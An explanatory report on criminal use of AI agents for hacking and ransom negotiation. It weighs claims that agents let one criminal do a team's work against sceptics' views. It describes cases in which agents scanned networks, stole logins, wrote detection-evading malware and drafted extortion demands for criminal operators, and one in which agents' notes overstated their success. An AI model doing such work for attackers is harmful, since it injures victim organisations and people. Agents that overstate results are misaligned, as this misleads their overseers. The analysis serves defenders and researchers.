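# Criminal use of AI agents for hacking and ransom negotiation

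## How ransomware and data extortion work, and what an AI agent is

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In data extortion, criminals demand payment not to publish or sell stolen data, with or without encrypting the victim's data. The damage can go well beyond the ransom. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, gives the example of the May 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. Staff lost access to appointment data, and some surgeons went looking for patients they had already operated on.

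Criminals have long automated parts of this work, such as scanning the internet for poorly protected devices. Some attackers now also delegate steps that require decisions to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. Companies use the same kind of software to write code and answer customers. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* that attackers were using agents to streamline several phases of break-ins, from scouting a network to stealing its data. "Super intelligence" means AI in this notice. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces the wording to an executive order of the Trump administration.

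### The stages of an attack

According to the NCSC, most extortion criminals first collect ways into many networks, then choose the owners who look worth extorting. Few victims pay, so studying a single company in advance makes little financial sense. Some groups do favour one sector, such as Vice Society, which repeatedly attacked schools and colleges after earlier attacks there succeeded.

Initial access, the first entry into a victim's systems, usually exploits a common weakness, such as a reused password or a device that nobody has updated. Often one person gets in and another carries out the rest of the attack. Initial access brokers buy stolen logins in bulk, check which ones work, estimate the size and wealth of each victim, and resell the best ones. In 2023 the NCSC put the resale price in the thousands of dollars. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average asking price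 of about $671 for 2025. The two figures may not cover the same goods, but the trade has not shrunk. Payments to brokers that analysts could trace rose from around $1 million in 2020 to $14 million.

The attacker moves from the first machine to others on the same network, looking for valuable files and enough control to hurt the business. This is called lateral movement. Attackers do much of it with tools that system administrators and security testers use legitimately, so defenders cannot just ban the tools. It takes time and some skill, and according to the NCSC many criminals are not especially good at it.

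The attackers then steal data, encrypt systems, or do both. Some groups choose based on the victim. They encrypt the systems of manufacturers and haulage firms, which cannot work without them, but only steal data from law firms and clinics, where confidentiality matters more. Attacks have been shifting towards theft. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the yearly assessment of online crime by the EU police agency Europol, attributes this shift to victims' preparations, which now leave large organisations better able to cope with losing data than with seeing it published.

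The criminals then demand payment, usually setting a short deadline and threatening to expose the victim on a leak site, a website where criminals name victims and publish stolen data. Some groups also phone staff or flood the victim's website with traffic. They also use the victim's legal risks as leverage. In the attack on Britain's Royal Mail, the extortionists pointed to a possible data-protection fine, though paying them would not necessarily have spared the company the fine.

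The attackers and the victim negotiate over a private channel, where the attackers may offer several things for sale. The security firm Group-IB says one group, Akira, offers four: decryption, proof that the stolen data has been deleted, an account of how the attackers got in, and a promise not to attack again. Victims can choose among them, but most pay for all four, and Akira's negotiators press them to decide quickly. The victim has no obvious way to make the attackers delete the data or keep their promise not to return.

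Victims almost always pay in cryptocurrency, which the criminals must then convert into spendable money without leading police to themselves. They pass it through mixers, which pool many people's coins to obscure who sent what to whom, or move it quickly from one cryptocurrency network to another. Specialists also sell this laundering as a service. The FDIC OIG, the inspector general of the US deposit insurer, reported on a police operation against one such service and described illicit funds crossing several networks within minutes.

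### Who does the work

Different people may carry out those stages. In the most common arrangement, ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply and maintain the encryption software, the payment site, the leak site and the portal for talking to victims. Affiliates obtain access to victims' systems, often from a broker, and carry out the attacks for a share of the proceeds.

The press tends to name the ransomware brand used in an attack, which can mislead readers about who carried it out. News reports attributed the Royal Mail attack to LockBit, but LockBit supplied the ransomware and an affiliate used it in the attack. LockBit's administrators denied responsibility until they worked out which affiliate had done it. English law treats supplying ransomware and attacking with it as different offences.

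Ransomware groups also have staff in ordinary office roles. A chart by Europol, *Ransomware groups business structure*, lists recruiters, a human resources department, legal teams and ransom negotiators alongside access brokers and money launderers. Groups compete for affiliates by adding services. DragonForce, for example, offers to analyse stolen data and draft letters and call scripts for pressuring a particular victim, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom. An article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, mentions in-house legal services at the group Qilin and AI chatbots at another group that is now defunct. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, many of them short-lived and with overlapping staff.

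The way ransoms are divided shows that affiliates' labour is scarce. According to the NCSC, the supplying group used to keep about 45% of a ransom, but by 2023 it was keeping less because suppliers were competing and affiliates were doing more of the work, with more skill. By 2025 Qilin's affiliates kept 80 to 85%. The encryption software is cheap. Criminals have listed the source code of one well-known family for as little as $2,000, and other code has leaked for free. An agent that could only write ransomware would therefore save a criminal little money compared with one that could do the affiliate's job, which is the best-paid part of the business.

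Europol distinguishes public programmes, which almost anyone can join; semi-closed groups, which recruit selectively; and closed groups, which write their own software and carry out their own attacks. The Conti group, which fell apart in 2022, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission. When its leader left, a wallet linked to him held about $95 million, and the remaining members could not pay the staff.

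### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is done or a person has to decide something.

Anthropic gives the example of an employee who returns from a business trip with a pile of receipts. A chatbot can explain how to fill in the expense form or read the amount off a photograph, but the employee still has to file the claim. A fixed script can file it by copying each amount into the right box and pressing submit. If the system rejects the hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the script stops or submits the same bill again, unless its programmer foresaw that message. An agent uses the rejection to choose its next step. It has no record of the limit, so it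 asks permission to fetch the company's expense policy, reads it, changes the claim and moves on to the next receipt.

An agent's abilities depend on its model and on three other parts that Anthropic names: the instructions and limits that surround the model, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in, including the files and systems it can reach. Without tools, the same model can read a receipt but not file it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) points out that people still set the agent's goal and permissions, even when it then works with little supervision and splits the job among other agents.

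The boundary between agents and scripts is blurred because many products run a language model along a path that a programmer set in advance. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's engineers call these products workflows and reserve "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds existing definitions "nebulous" and uses a looser one based on four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct action on the environment, and generality. To qualify, a system had to manage at least three tool uses on its own, without step-by-step instructions. The index uses words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying humanlike intentions.

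Staufer and colleagues observe that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. In a break-in, the agent runs the same loop as before, but responds to a refused login instead of a rejected hotel bill. The FBI tells victims to recognise an agent by the visible signs of this loop: very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that have just failed, and immediate use of any new password it finds.

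### Generated, assisted, operated

"AI attack" can mean different things. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 investigation for the security firm Bitdefender, sorts these attacks into three categories. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malicious software, often in bulk. In an AI-assisted attack, people develop the tools themselves and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, AI works inside the victim's systems, choosing commands, reading the output and adjusting.

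The first two categories describe how criminals make their software, and only the third describes who or what runs the attack. Criminals also use AI for much besides making software, such as drafting deceptive emails. "AI-assisted" describes those uses well enough too, as long as people use the model to prepare or speed up work that they carry out themselves. Even an AI-operated attack has an operator, the person who directs it, however many of the steps the agent takes.

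Real cases do not always fit the scheme. Baciu set it out while reporting a ransomware attack on British schools that he judged to be partly human-run and partly agent-run. When someone calls an attack AI-operated, it is therefore worth asking which stages the agent handled and who decided to move from one to the next.

### Where public knowledge comes from

Answers to that come mainly from three kinds of witness, each with a partial view and something to gain.

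An AI developer such as Anthropic can review what a banned user asked for and what the model did. This kind of source gives the closest view of how criminal and model divide the work. Anthropic's largest published study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The 832 are a subset that Anthropic selected because it knew enough about what their users were doing, so percentages drawn from them describe well-documented misuse rather than misuse in general. A developer also sees only the use of its own models. It can't see what a criminal does with an open-weight model, whose published files anyone can run without supervision, and it may never learn whether a victim paid. Publishing lets a developer show that its safeguards, the measures it takes against misuse, catch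 people, and it also advertises how capable the model is.

Security firms investigate the same events by examining the victim's machines and logs. Some handle many cases; DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), for example, summarises one response firm's findings from more than 800 incidents in a single year. Such firms can establish what the attacker did and when, but they mostly have to infer from speed and style whether an agent did it. Bitdefender's investigators could not examine the attacker's computer, so they could not tell which model was involved or even whether a person was pasting text back and forth.

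These firms also sell protection, and they can claim more than their evidence supports. The ISACA article, by a consultant at a security company, opens with the claim that AI is "enabling nation-state actors to automate up to 90% of intrusions". The only case it describes with a similar figure is an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic, in which agents did 80 to 90% of the work. The opening sentence presents the result of that one campaign as a general capability.

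Police can compel disclosure, seize evidence and connect victims who do not know of one another, but their public notices give little detail. The FBI's December warning draws on victims' reports and its own investigations, but Skinner notes that the bureau did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and announced no arrests. It is therefore unclear how much of the activity was crime for money. Police also depend on victims coming forward, and the FBI lists easier reporting among the aims of its 2026 cyber strategy. Police learn most from seized servers and leaked chats about groups that buy services from others, because closed groups leave fewer traces there. Police also have their own interests at stake, as Europol uses its assessment of the threat to argue for more investment in police AI and wider access to data.

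Counts of attacks are often based on leak sites, which omit victims who paid and so are a poor guide to how often extortion succeeds. Estimates of what AI agents are worth to businesses need caution too, because Staufer and colleagues warn that they are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

People who have read all this evidence still disagree about how much agents change the crime. Agents might let fewer or less skilled people extort more victims, or they might mainly speed up attacks that would have happened anyway. People also disagree about what developers, governments and likely victims should do, given that nearly everything that makes an agent useful to an extortionist also makes it useful to an employee processing receipts.

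## The view that agents let one criminal do the work of a team

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) states this view most boldly, saying that with AI "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". The FBI came close to the same position in an alert of 13 November 2026, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which said that agents let small groups run several break-in campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before. Google's analysts talk more about speed, but in November they also wrote of the tools' "massive scaling potential", as quoted in Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

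All three organisations investigate attacks directly and see evidence that outsiders don't. Their case is mostly a list of incidents, but it rests on an economic argument, and understanding that argument makes the incidents easier to judge.

### The argument from the cost of labour

The argument is that ransomware groups are short of skilled people, which is why affiliates can keep most of each ransom. Software and scanning are cheap, but somebody still has to explore each network, work out why a step failed, find the valuable files and read enough of them to judge what they are worth. One person can do that in only a few networks at a time. On this view, the number of attacks depends more on how many hours of skilled work the criminals have available than on how many companies are vulnerable.

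An agent can do some of a team's work because it can work around errors that would stop a script. An operator can also start a second agent in minutes, whereas taking on a second affiliate means finding someone, trusting them and giving them a share of the proceeds. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that for smaller groups, including ransomware crews, AI lowers the cost of work that might once have needed a specialist.

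If each attempt costs less, more victims are worth attacking. A criminal breaks even when the average income from an attempt equals its cost, and an example with invented round numbers shows how far that point can move. Suppose an attempt takes 50 hours of a criminal's time, worth $100 an hour, plus $1,000 to buy access and rent servers. One attempt in 50 ends in a payment, and the criminal keeps half of it after paying the ransomware supplier and the launderers, so an attempt brings in an average of 1% of the ransom. Now suppose an agent cuts the criminal's time to four hours and costs $100 to run.

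| Invented figures | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal's time | $5,000 | $400 |
| Running the agent | $0 | $100 |
| Access and servers | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Ransom needed to break even | $600,000 | $150,000 |

A company that could pay at most $200,000 would be worth attacking only in the second column. The criminal could also make 500 attempts in a working year of 2,000 hours instead of 40, so in this example one person does the work of a team of about a dozen.

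Some costs do not fall. Brokers still charge for access, and the ransomware supplier and launderers still take a cut. Even if labour were free, the break-even ransom in the example would be $100,000. The risk of arrest doesn't fall either, and it may rise, since 500 attempts leave more evidence than 40.

The calculation is most sensitive to the chance of payment, so the argument holds only if agents succeed often enough as well as costing less. There is no reason to assume that the chance of payment stays the same. If agents' attempts were half as likely to end in a payment, perhaps because defenders noticed them more often, the break-even ransom would double to $300,000. At one payment in 200 attempts, it would return to $600,000, and using an agent would gain the criminal nothing per attempt.

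Criminals do not always pay for the computing, either. Google found some of them stealing access to paid AI services and reselling it, and others running AI systems on companies' cloud accounts. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that some of these companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million in total. Part of the cost of an attack can therefore fall on a victim unconnected to the company under attack. The size of the bills suggests that heavy use of AI is expensive, although one stolen account may serve many buyers.

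### One operator and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic based its claim about teams on an operation it tracks as GTG-2002, which it described in August 2025. One criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for data extortion against organisations in several countries. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations "potentially" affected in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data the agent had stolen, rather than encrypting the organisations' systems, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

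The agent took part in every stage. It scanned thousands of the remote-access points that staff use to connect to their employers' networks, and sorted the results by country and type of technology. The criminal chose victims from these results rather than from a fixed list. Once inside a network, the agent identified the most important systems, extracted sets of login details and helped the criminal move from one system to another. It also wrote malicious software and disguised it as ordinary programs. When early attempts to get past security software failed, it produced new versions.

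The agent then copied out and organised data, including social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents. It worked through several victims' files at the same time. Finally, it helped to set and word the demands.

In the ransomware trade, those are jobs for several people: an access broker, an affiliate, a developer and someone to analyse the stolen data. The best reason to take the comparison with a team seriously is that the agent covered several specialisms, rather than just doing one specialist's job faster. Its user would otherwise have had to learn them, hire for them or do without.

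It is harder to tell how much the criminal contributed. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions that set out preferred methods. Anthropic says these were only a guide, and that the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. But Anthropic also describes the agent's part in the live break-ins as "assistance" and "guidance", which could equally describe a person at the keyboard asking the agent for help. The scanning and sorting look more clearly like delegated work.

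The count of 17 victims does not establish how many people's work the agent did, because Anthropic gives no figures for what a lone extortionist achieved before or how long a team would have taken to attack the same victims. It also does not report how many victims paid. In the same report, the company says more cautiously that an individual would have found such attacks "more difficult and time-consuming" to carry out by hand. The evidence supports this claim well, while the claim that an agent did the work of an entire team is a reasonable interpretation of that evidence.

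Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It also began developing a classifier, a program that flags this kind of activity, and a second new detection method, and it gave partners technical details so that they could look for the same behaviour. By then, at least 17 organisations had potentially been harmed. A criminal who uses agents in place of a team can lose access to all of them at once if the supplier notices. But the criminal may be able to set up again with another supplier, and Anthropic thought its cases probably reflected how people misuse all the leading models.

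Anthropic also predicted that operations like this one would become increasingly common as AI made sophisticated crime easier. In a later study of 832 banned accounts, it concluded that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones.

### Mass theft of logins in under six hours

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reviews criminals' and spies' use of AI every quarter, drawing on the work of Mandiant, the company's incident response unit. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. The September edition reported a crime that fits the labour argument better than GTG-2002 does in one respect, because investigators could time it.

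SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 an attacker, whom Google suspects of working for money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Working from inside the first victim's systems, the agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected login details. They fixed errors without waiting for a person. Because the traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses, it did not look suspicious.

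The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and obtained thousands of login details belonging to third parties. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* notes that this speed and scale are usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups. The six hours are significant because they include planning and building the campaign, which used to take more of a person's time. A quick scan alone would prove little, since criminals had fast automated scans long before they had agents.

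ITPro reports in its opening sentence that the agents also broke into the cloud systems, whereas SiliconANGLE reports that the break-in happened before the attacker assembled the agents. If SiliconANGLE has the order right, a person may have carried out the break-in, which made everything else possible.

The campaign also stopped at stealing logins, which can be used for extortion. Thousands of stolen logins do not mean thousands of victims, since many will be out of date or give access to nothing valuable. Agents are also starting to do the access brokers' job of testing logins. CyberInsider reports that Google found another attacker's server, left open to the internet, running an agent-based system that could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys.

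According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the six-hour campaign was significant for its speed and independence, but saw no new hacking technique in it. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said more generally that "we can assume" all attackers now use AI in some capacity, though this is an assumption rather than a count. He also predicted that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". The campaign shows that a criminal can work at this pace, but a single case can't establish how many do.

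### What changed for Google between September and November

In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets. The closest case it had found was a suspected Chinese espionage group that had only tried to build one. Google reversed that finding in its November edition, published on the 16th. It announced the edition under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), on a page that also promotes its own AI defence product.

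Google's researchers found an attacker's server that was open to the internet. It held a system in which several agents, using more than one language model, watched for security fixes to widely used software. Otto explains that when a fix appeared, the agents worked out what it repaired, wrote a program to attack machines that still lacked the fix, and ran that program. The server also held tools for exploring a network after a break-in, guessing passwords, leaving a way back in and removing rival attackers' back doors. Comments in Russian suggested a Russian-speaking operator, and data from victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

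The case is relevant to the labour argument because the agents did a specialist's job, working out an unpublished attack from a published fix. An ordinary affiliate would usually have to wait for someone else to do this. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first case her group had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole sequence of finding a weakness, writing the attack and using it to get in. Computer owners therefore have less time to install fixes. Costello points out that a fix is public as soon as it is released but protects only those who have installed it.

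Costello was careful to say that Google had found a system "set up to" go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step. The server held stolen data, so the operator had real victims, but Matthews reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Google's researchers named no group or state, and the evidence Otto and Matthews describe does not establish that the operator wanted money.

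An August 2026 campaign against organisations using an Australian company's print-management software provides better evidence of scale. Information Age reports that the attackers used language models to test known weaknesses, list targets and carry out attacks on hundreds of organisations. This fits Hultquist's summary of the November findings, in which he said most attackers are still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

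Google's evidence on quality is less favourable to the attackers. After developers fixed two flaws in common web software on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Autonomous tools also tend to leave traces that security teams can recognise. The break-even sum is weakest here, because cheap attempts help a criminal only if enough of them succeed. Broken attack programs may take up some of defenders' attention without making anyone much money.

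Google also counted 22 cases in August of attackers exploiting flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. The monthly figure had been 11 earlier in 2026 and had averaged eight in 2025. One would expect an increase like this if agents were taking over specialist research, but the count covers all such attacks, whether or not they involved AI.

Some of the report's forecasts rest on more assumptions than others. Google considers it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using these systems against organisations around the world, a continuation of what its researchers had already seen. It also expects the technology to improve, making attacks harder to detect and able to be run by fewer people. The second forecast depends on better models and on attackers learning to hide the traces that now give them away. Vanderlee cites the steady improvement of language models as one reason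 to expect it.

### The FBI's two warnings

The FBI's warning of 5 December 2026 updated the alert of 13 November. The November alert dealt with a single agent system, which its developer had released free of charge in July for authorised security testing. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agents carry it out with little further input. The FBI said various attackers had been using the system since at least August.

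The developer withdrew the system on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 publicly visible control panels for the system between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these, so the count doesn't measure criminal use. It does show that an agent of this kind is now cheap to obtain, whereas a skilled accomplice would want a large share of the ransom.

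The FBI's claims about small groups running campaigns in parallel and people with minimal expertise carrying out complex break-ins come from its November alert. The alert's clearest example of crime for money was a set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The bureau did not say how many people were behind the attacks or how skilled they were, so the example shows that criminals used agents for profit, but not that the agents replaced a team.

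The alert also stated that some attackers had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. This figure probably does not come from criminals, because The Hacker News gives the same time for several break-ins that Microsoft attributed to a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group's agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. Criminals can get the same software, but they would not necessarily match the group's pace.

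In its alert, the FBI found the agents particularly good at attacking neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications that individual departments had built for themselves. Large companies have many of these systems and protect them less than their main products. They were safe partly because few attackers had the time to go through them all. Cheaper labour therefore exposes more small companies and also more of each large one. The break-even sum leaves out this second effect.

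In December the FBI widened its warning from that one system to AI agents in general. It said that attackers using agents combine many small configuration mistakes to gain administrative control of a network much faster than people could. It therefore advised organisations to let their systems cut off stolen logins and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. This advice implies that the bureau believes defenders can no longer count on having time to confer before acting.

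The December warning contains less evidence of results. The FBI wrote of "malicious cyber actors" without separating criminals from states. It listed suspect internet addresses and described the activity connected with them, most of which was scouting and testing logins, including cases where the target had refused access. An agent makes such attempts easy, but they fall far short of stealing a database or collecting a ransom.

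The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert the same week and went slightly further than the FBI. Skinner reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such systems at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News notes that CISA gave no number and did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. CISA judged that attackers were using the same tactics against the same weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations at once.

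The Hacker News adds that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work. This is consistent with the view that one criminal can do the work of a team, which predicts that a person will direct the agents doing the labour and that more organisations will be under attack at once. CISA and Google describe roughly this pattern. There is much less evidence for the prediction that criminals will turn to victims who were once too small to bother with. GTG-2002's victims included religious institutions, but also a defence contractor and a financial institution, and neither that case nor the later ones show whether the typical victim is getting smaller.

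## The view that agents speed up familiar crime without changing it

The sceptics' main point is also CISA's, that attackers are using the same tactics against the same weaknesses, only faster. They accept most of the incidents that the FBI, Google and Anthropic describe, but deny that these are a new kind of crime. "What has changed is the clock," John Peterson, chief technology officer of the British security company Sophos, said in its *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (July 2026). He argues that attackers still have to get in, move through the network and take data out by routes that defenders can watch.

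Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told a Dublin conference in November that it was "marketing nonsense" to think AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*).

Both companies sell defences, so they gain if customers believe those defences still work, but alarm about new threats also helps sell them. Five days after Larson's talk, Moore (2026) reported in *Every organization has to invest in getting this right* that Proofpoint's own chief executive was warning of "a whole new generation of cyber threats".

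### Old ways in, at a faster pace

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) makes the sceptical case with the most data. Sophos investigates thousands of incidents a year, monitors criminal forums and collects technical records from more than 625,000 customers. It concludes that AI helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster, and that evidence of entirely new types of attack is "limited rather than absent".

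Figures on how attackers get in support the view that the crime is familiar. Sophos (2026) analysed 661 incidents in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Al Bawaba (2026) reports that 67% of them began with attacks on identity, such as the use of stolen passwords, often with no new tools or techniques. A stolen password works equally well for a person and an agent. But the sample ends before most of the agent attacks that Google and the FBI have described, so it can't show how those usually begin.

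The clearest example of the faster pace comes from an attacker that Sophos calls STAC6994. In May 2026, Sophos found a rogue device in a customer's network on which about a dozen agents were writing malicious programs and testing them against security software, including Sophos's own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection. Sophos estimates that this took days instead of the weeks a human developer would have needed. A person reviewed the results, and Sophos found no sign of AI inside the malware the attacker later used. The agents' notes recorded almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence did not fully support this claim.

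The case gives less support to the claim that existing defences still stop these attacks. Sophos said in its press release that it learned enough from the operation to defeat attacks before they reached real victims, but wrote in its report that the same operator later used the agents' work to deploy ransomware and steal data. Both accounts can be true if the victims were not Sophos customers, but then the protection came from Sophos discovering the operation, which other companies had not done.

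In *AI Compressed Attack Timelines to Days. The Identity Layer Can’t Keep Up*, Callahan cites another Sophos figure: 97% of incidents involving stolen logins happened where multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, was already on. An organisation can switch it on without covering every account, so the figure does not show that the check is useless, but it does show that having a standard defence does not guarantee protection.

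Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews the company's own cases from July 2025 to June 2026 to see what "AI attack" meant in practice. Analysts had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, but 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off an alarm, and 27 merely contained an AI-related word. Analysts added four cases from other investigations to the remaining 34. In 35 of these 38 cases, criminals were using AI products as bait or attacking them, mostly by offering fake copies of popular AI software. Ordinary malware defences worked on the fake software because only the branding was new.

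In the three remaining cases, criminals had used AI, or probably had, and a person was in charge each time. One was STAC6994. In another, an attacker used a coding agent to build a remote-control program, which Sophos's software flagged as soon as it reached a monitored machine. The third was a ransomware attack in which the attacker may have used AI to write the tools. The ransomware encrypted its own extortion note, so the victim could not read the demand.

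Proofpoint has collected more mistakes of this kind. Its review *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), published on 4 December, contrasts warnings of AI-improved email attacks with a "much sloppier" reality. Larson's talk gives examples. One group, TA4903, used to impersonate US government bodies convincingly. Since it adopted AI, its messages have often not matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have been blank. Its fake websites now look alike, which makes them easier to spot. Proofpoint also often finds malware that does not run, or does something quite different from what its code comments describe.

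These examples show that AI can make a competent criminal worse. However, Coker's account of the talk doesn't include how many AI-made campaigns failed, or how many campaigns failed before criminals had AI. Most of the examples also involve deceptive emails and the websites they lead to, the stage of an attack an email security company sees best. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found in March that most malicious use of AI was for producing text, code or media, with people still in control, so Proofpoint is describing a common kind of use. But Proofpoint's examples provide little evidence of how well an agent performs once it is inside a network.

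### Why criminals have little reason to invent

The sceptics can also explain why so little is new. Inventing a method of attack takes time and skill and may produce nothing, whereas a criminal can buy one that works. MSSP Alert's *Attackers Relying More on AI, Inexpensive Components in Campaigns, HP Says* describes attackers assembling campaigns from cheap parts sold on hacking forums, with only small changes. Stolen passwords are also plentiful. Flashpoint (2026), a company that monitors criminal forums and chat channels, counted 3.3 billion stolen logins and access tokens from machines infected in 2025. While enough of these still work, a new way into networks adds little to a criminal's income, and agents are most useful for lowering the cost of attacks that already make money.

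Alex Holland, a researcher at the computer maker HP, describes attackers who choose speed and low cost over quality. "They are not using AI to raise the bar," he says in Digital Reviews' *AI supercharged script kiddy threats*. He adds that their campaigns are basic but still work.

This is a problem for the argument from sloppiness, because sloppy work is good enough for a criminal if it brings in more than it costs. In the earlier break-even example, using an agent stayed worthwhile until its success rate had fallen by three-quarters. Larson may be right that AI makes many attacks worse, but those attacks may still be more profitable.

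The economic argument also implies that criminals will develop new methods when their old ones stop making money. The shift from encrypting data to stealing it fits this, since it came after victims became better prepared. STAC6994 fits too, because that attacker used a dozen agents to try to get past security software, a step where existing defences do block attacks. The security firm ESET has documented more than 100 tools that attackers use to disable such software, according to Intelligent CISO's *Issue 101*.

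ESET also found that ransomware activity rose in the first half of 2026 while the proportion of victims paying fell. Criminals whose success rate is falling can attack more people or look for better methods, and the rise in activity suggests that so far they have mostly attacked more people. If the proportion of victims who pay keeps falling, criminals will have less reason to stay with familiar methods. So the argument is stronger as an explanation of why new methods were scarce in 2026 than as a prediction that they will stay scarce.

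### How claims get inflated

Sceptics also have reason to be cautious because several of the most alarming claims about AI crime proved unfounded when someone checked them.

In March 2026 Flashpoint reported that criminals' online discussion of AI had grown by 1,500% in a month, from 362,000 mentions in November 2025 to over 6 million in December. Flashpoint's own heading above the figure called these discussions "illicit activity", and its *Navigating 2026's Converged Threats* (2026) used both terms on one page. The same day, the trade site Channel Insider published *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges 1,500%, Report Finds* (2026), although the article under that headline correctly described the figure as discussions. *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, then reported a 1,500% surge in "AI-enabled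 cybercrime" and classed it as harm that had already happened. The OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's entries as its official view.

The figure is unreliable even as a measure of discussion. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* correctly calls it a count of discussions, but also gives a total of more than 1.5 billion illicit discussions of AI. Twelve months at December's peak would be only about 72 million, so the two numbers can't be counts of the same thing over one year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of 2026. That is about 3.7 million a month, well below December's figure if the method was the same. Flashpoint also describes heavy spamming on these channels, and repeated advertisements can raise a count of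 posts without any increase in crime.

In August 2025, ESET found PromptLock, an AI-powered ransomware program, and at first took it for an active threat. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that researchers at New York University's engineering school, with doctoral candidate Md Raz as lead author, had written it to show that such a program was possible. The prototype showed what a language model could do, but it was not evidence that criminals were using one this way. Google has since found attackers making malware that queries a language model while it runs. Sophos describes two examples, an experiment and a program that state-backed hackers used against Ukraine, but neither shows a ransomware group doing the same.

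The most influential of the three claims came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), which carried MIT's name. The paper linked 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 to groups that used AI. In its summary, this became the much stronger claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at the business school MIT Sloan and two at Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for assessing cyber risk.

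The paper reached the percentage by counting every attack recorded for the eight groups it named as users of AI. In its own data, those attacks add up to exactly 2,272, the number it attributed to AI.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source the authors cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
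| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's post on detecting the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's study calling the group AI-powered |

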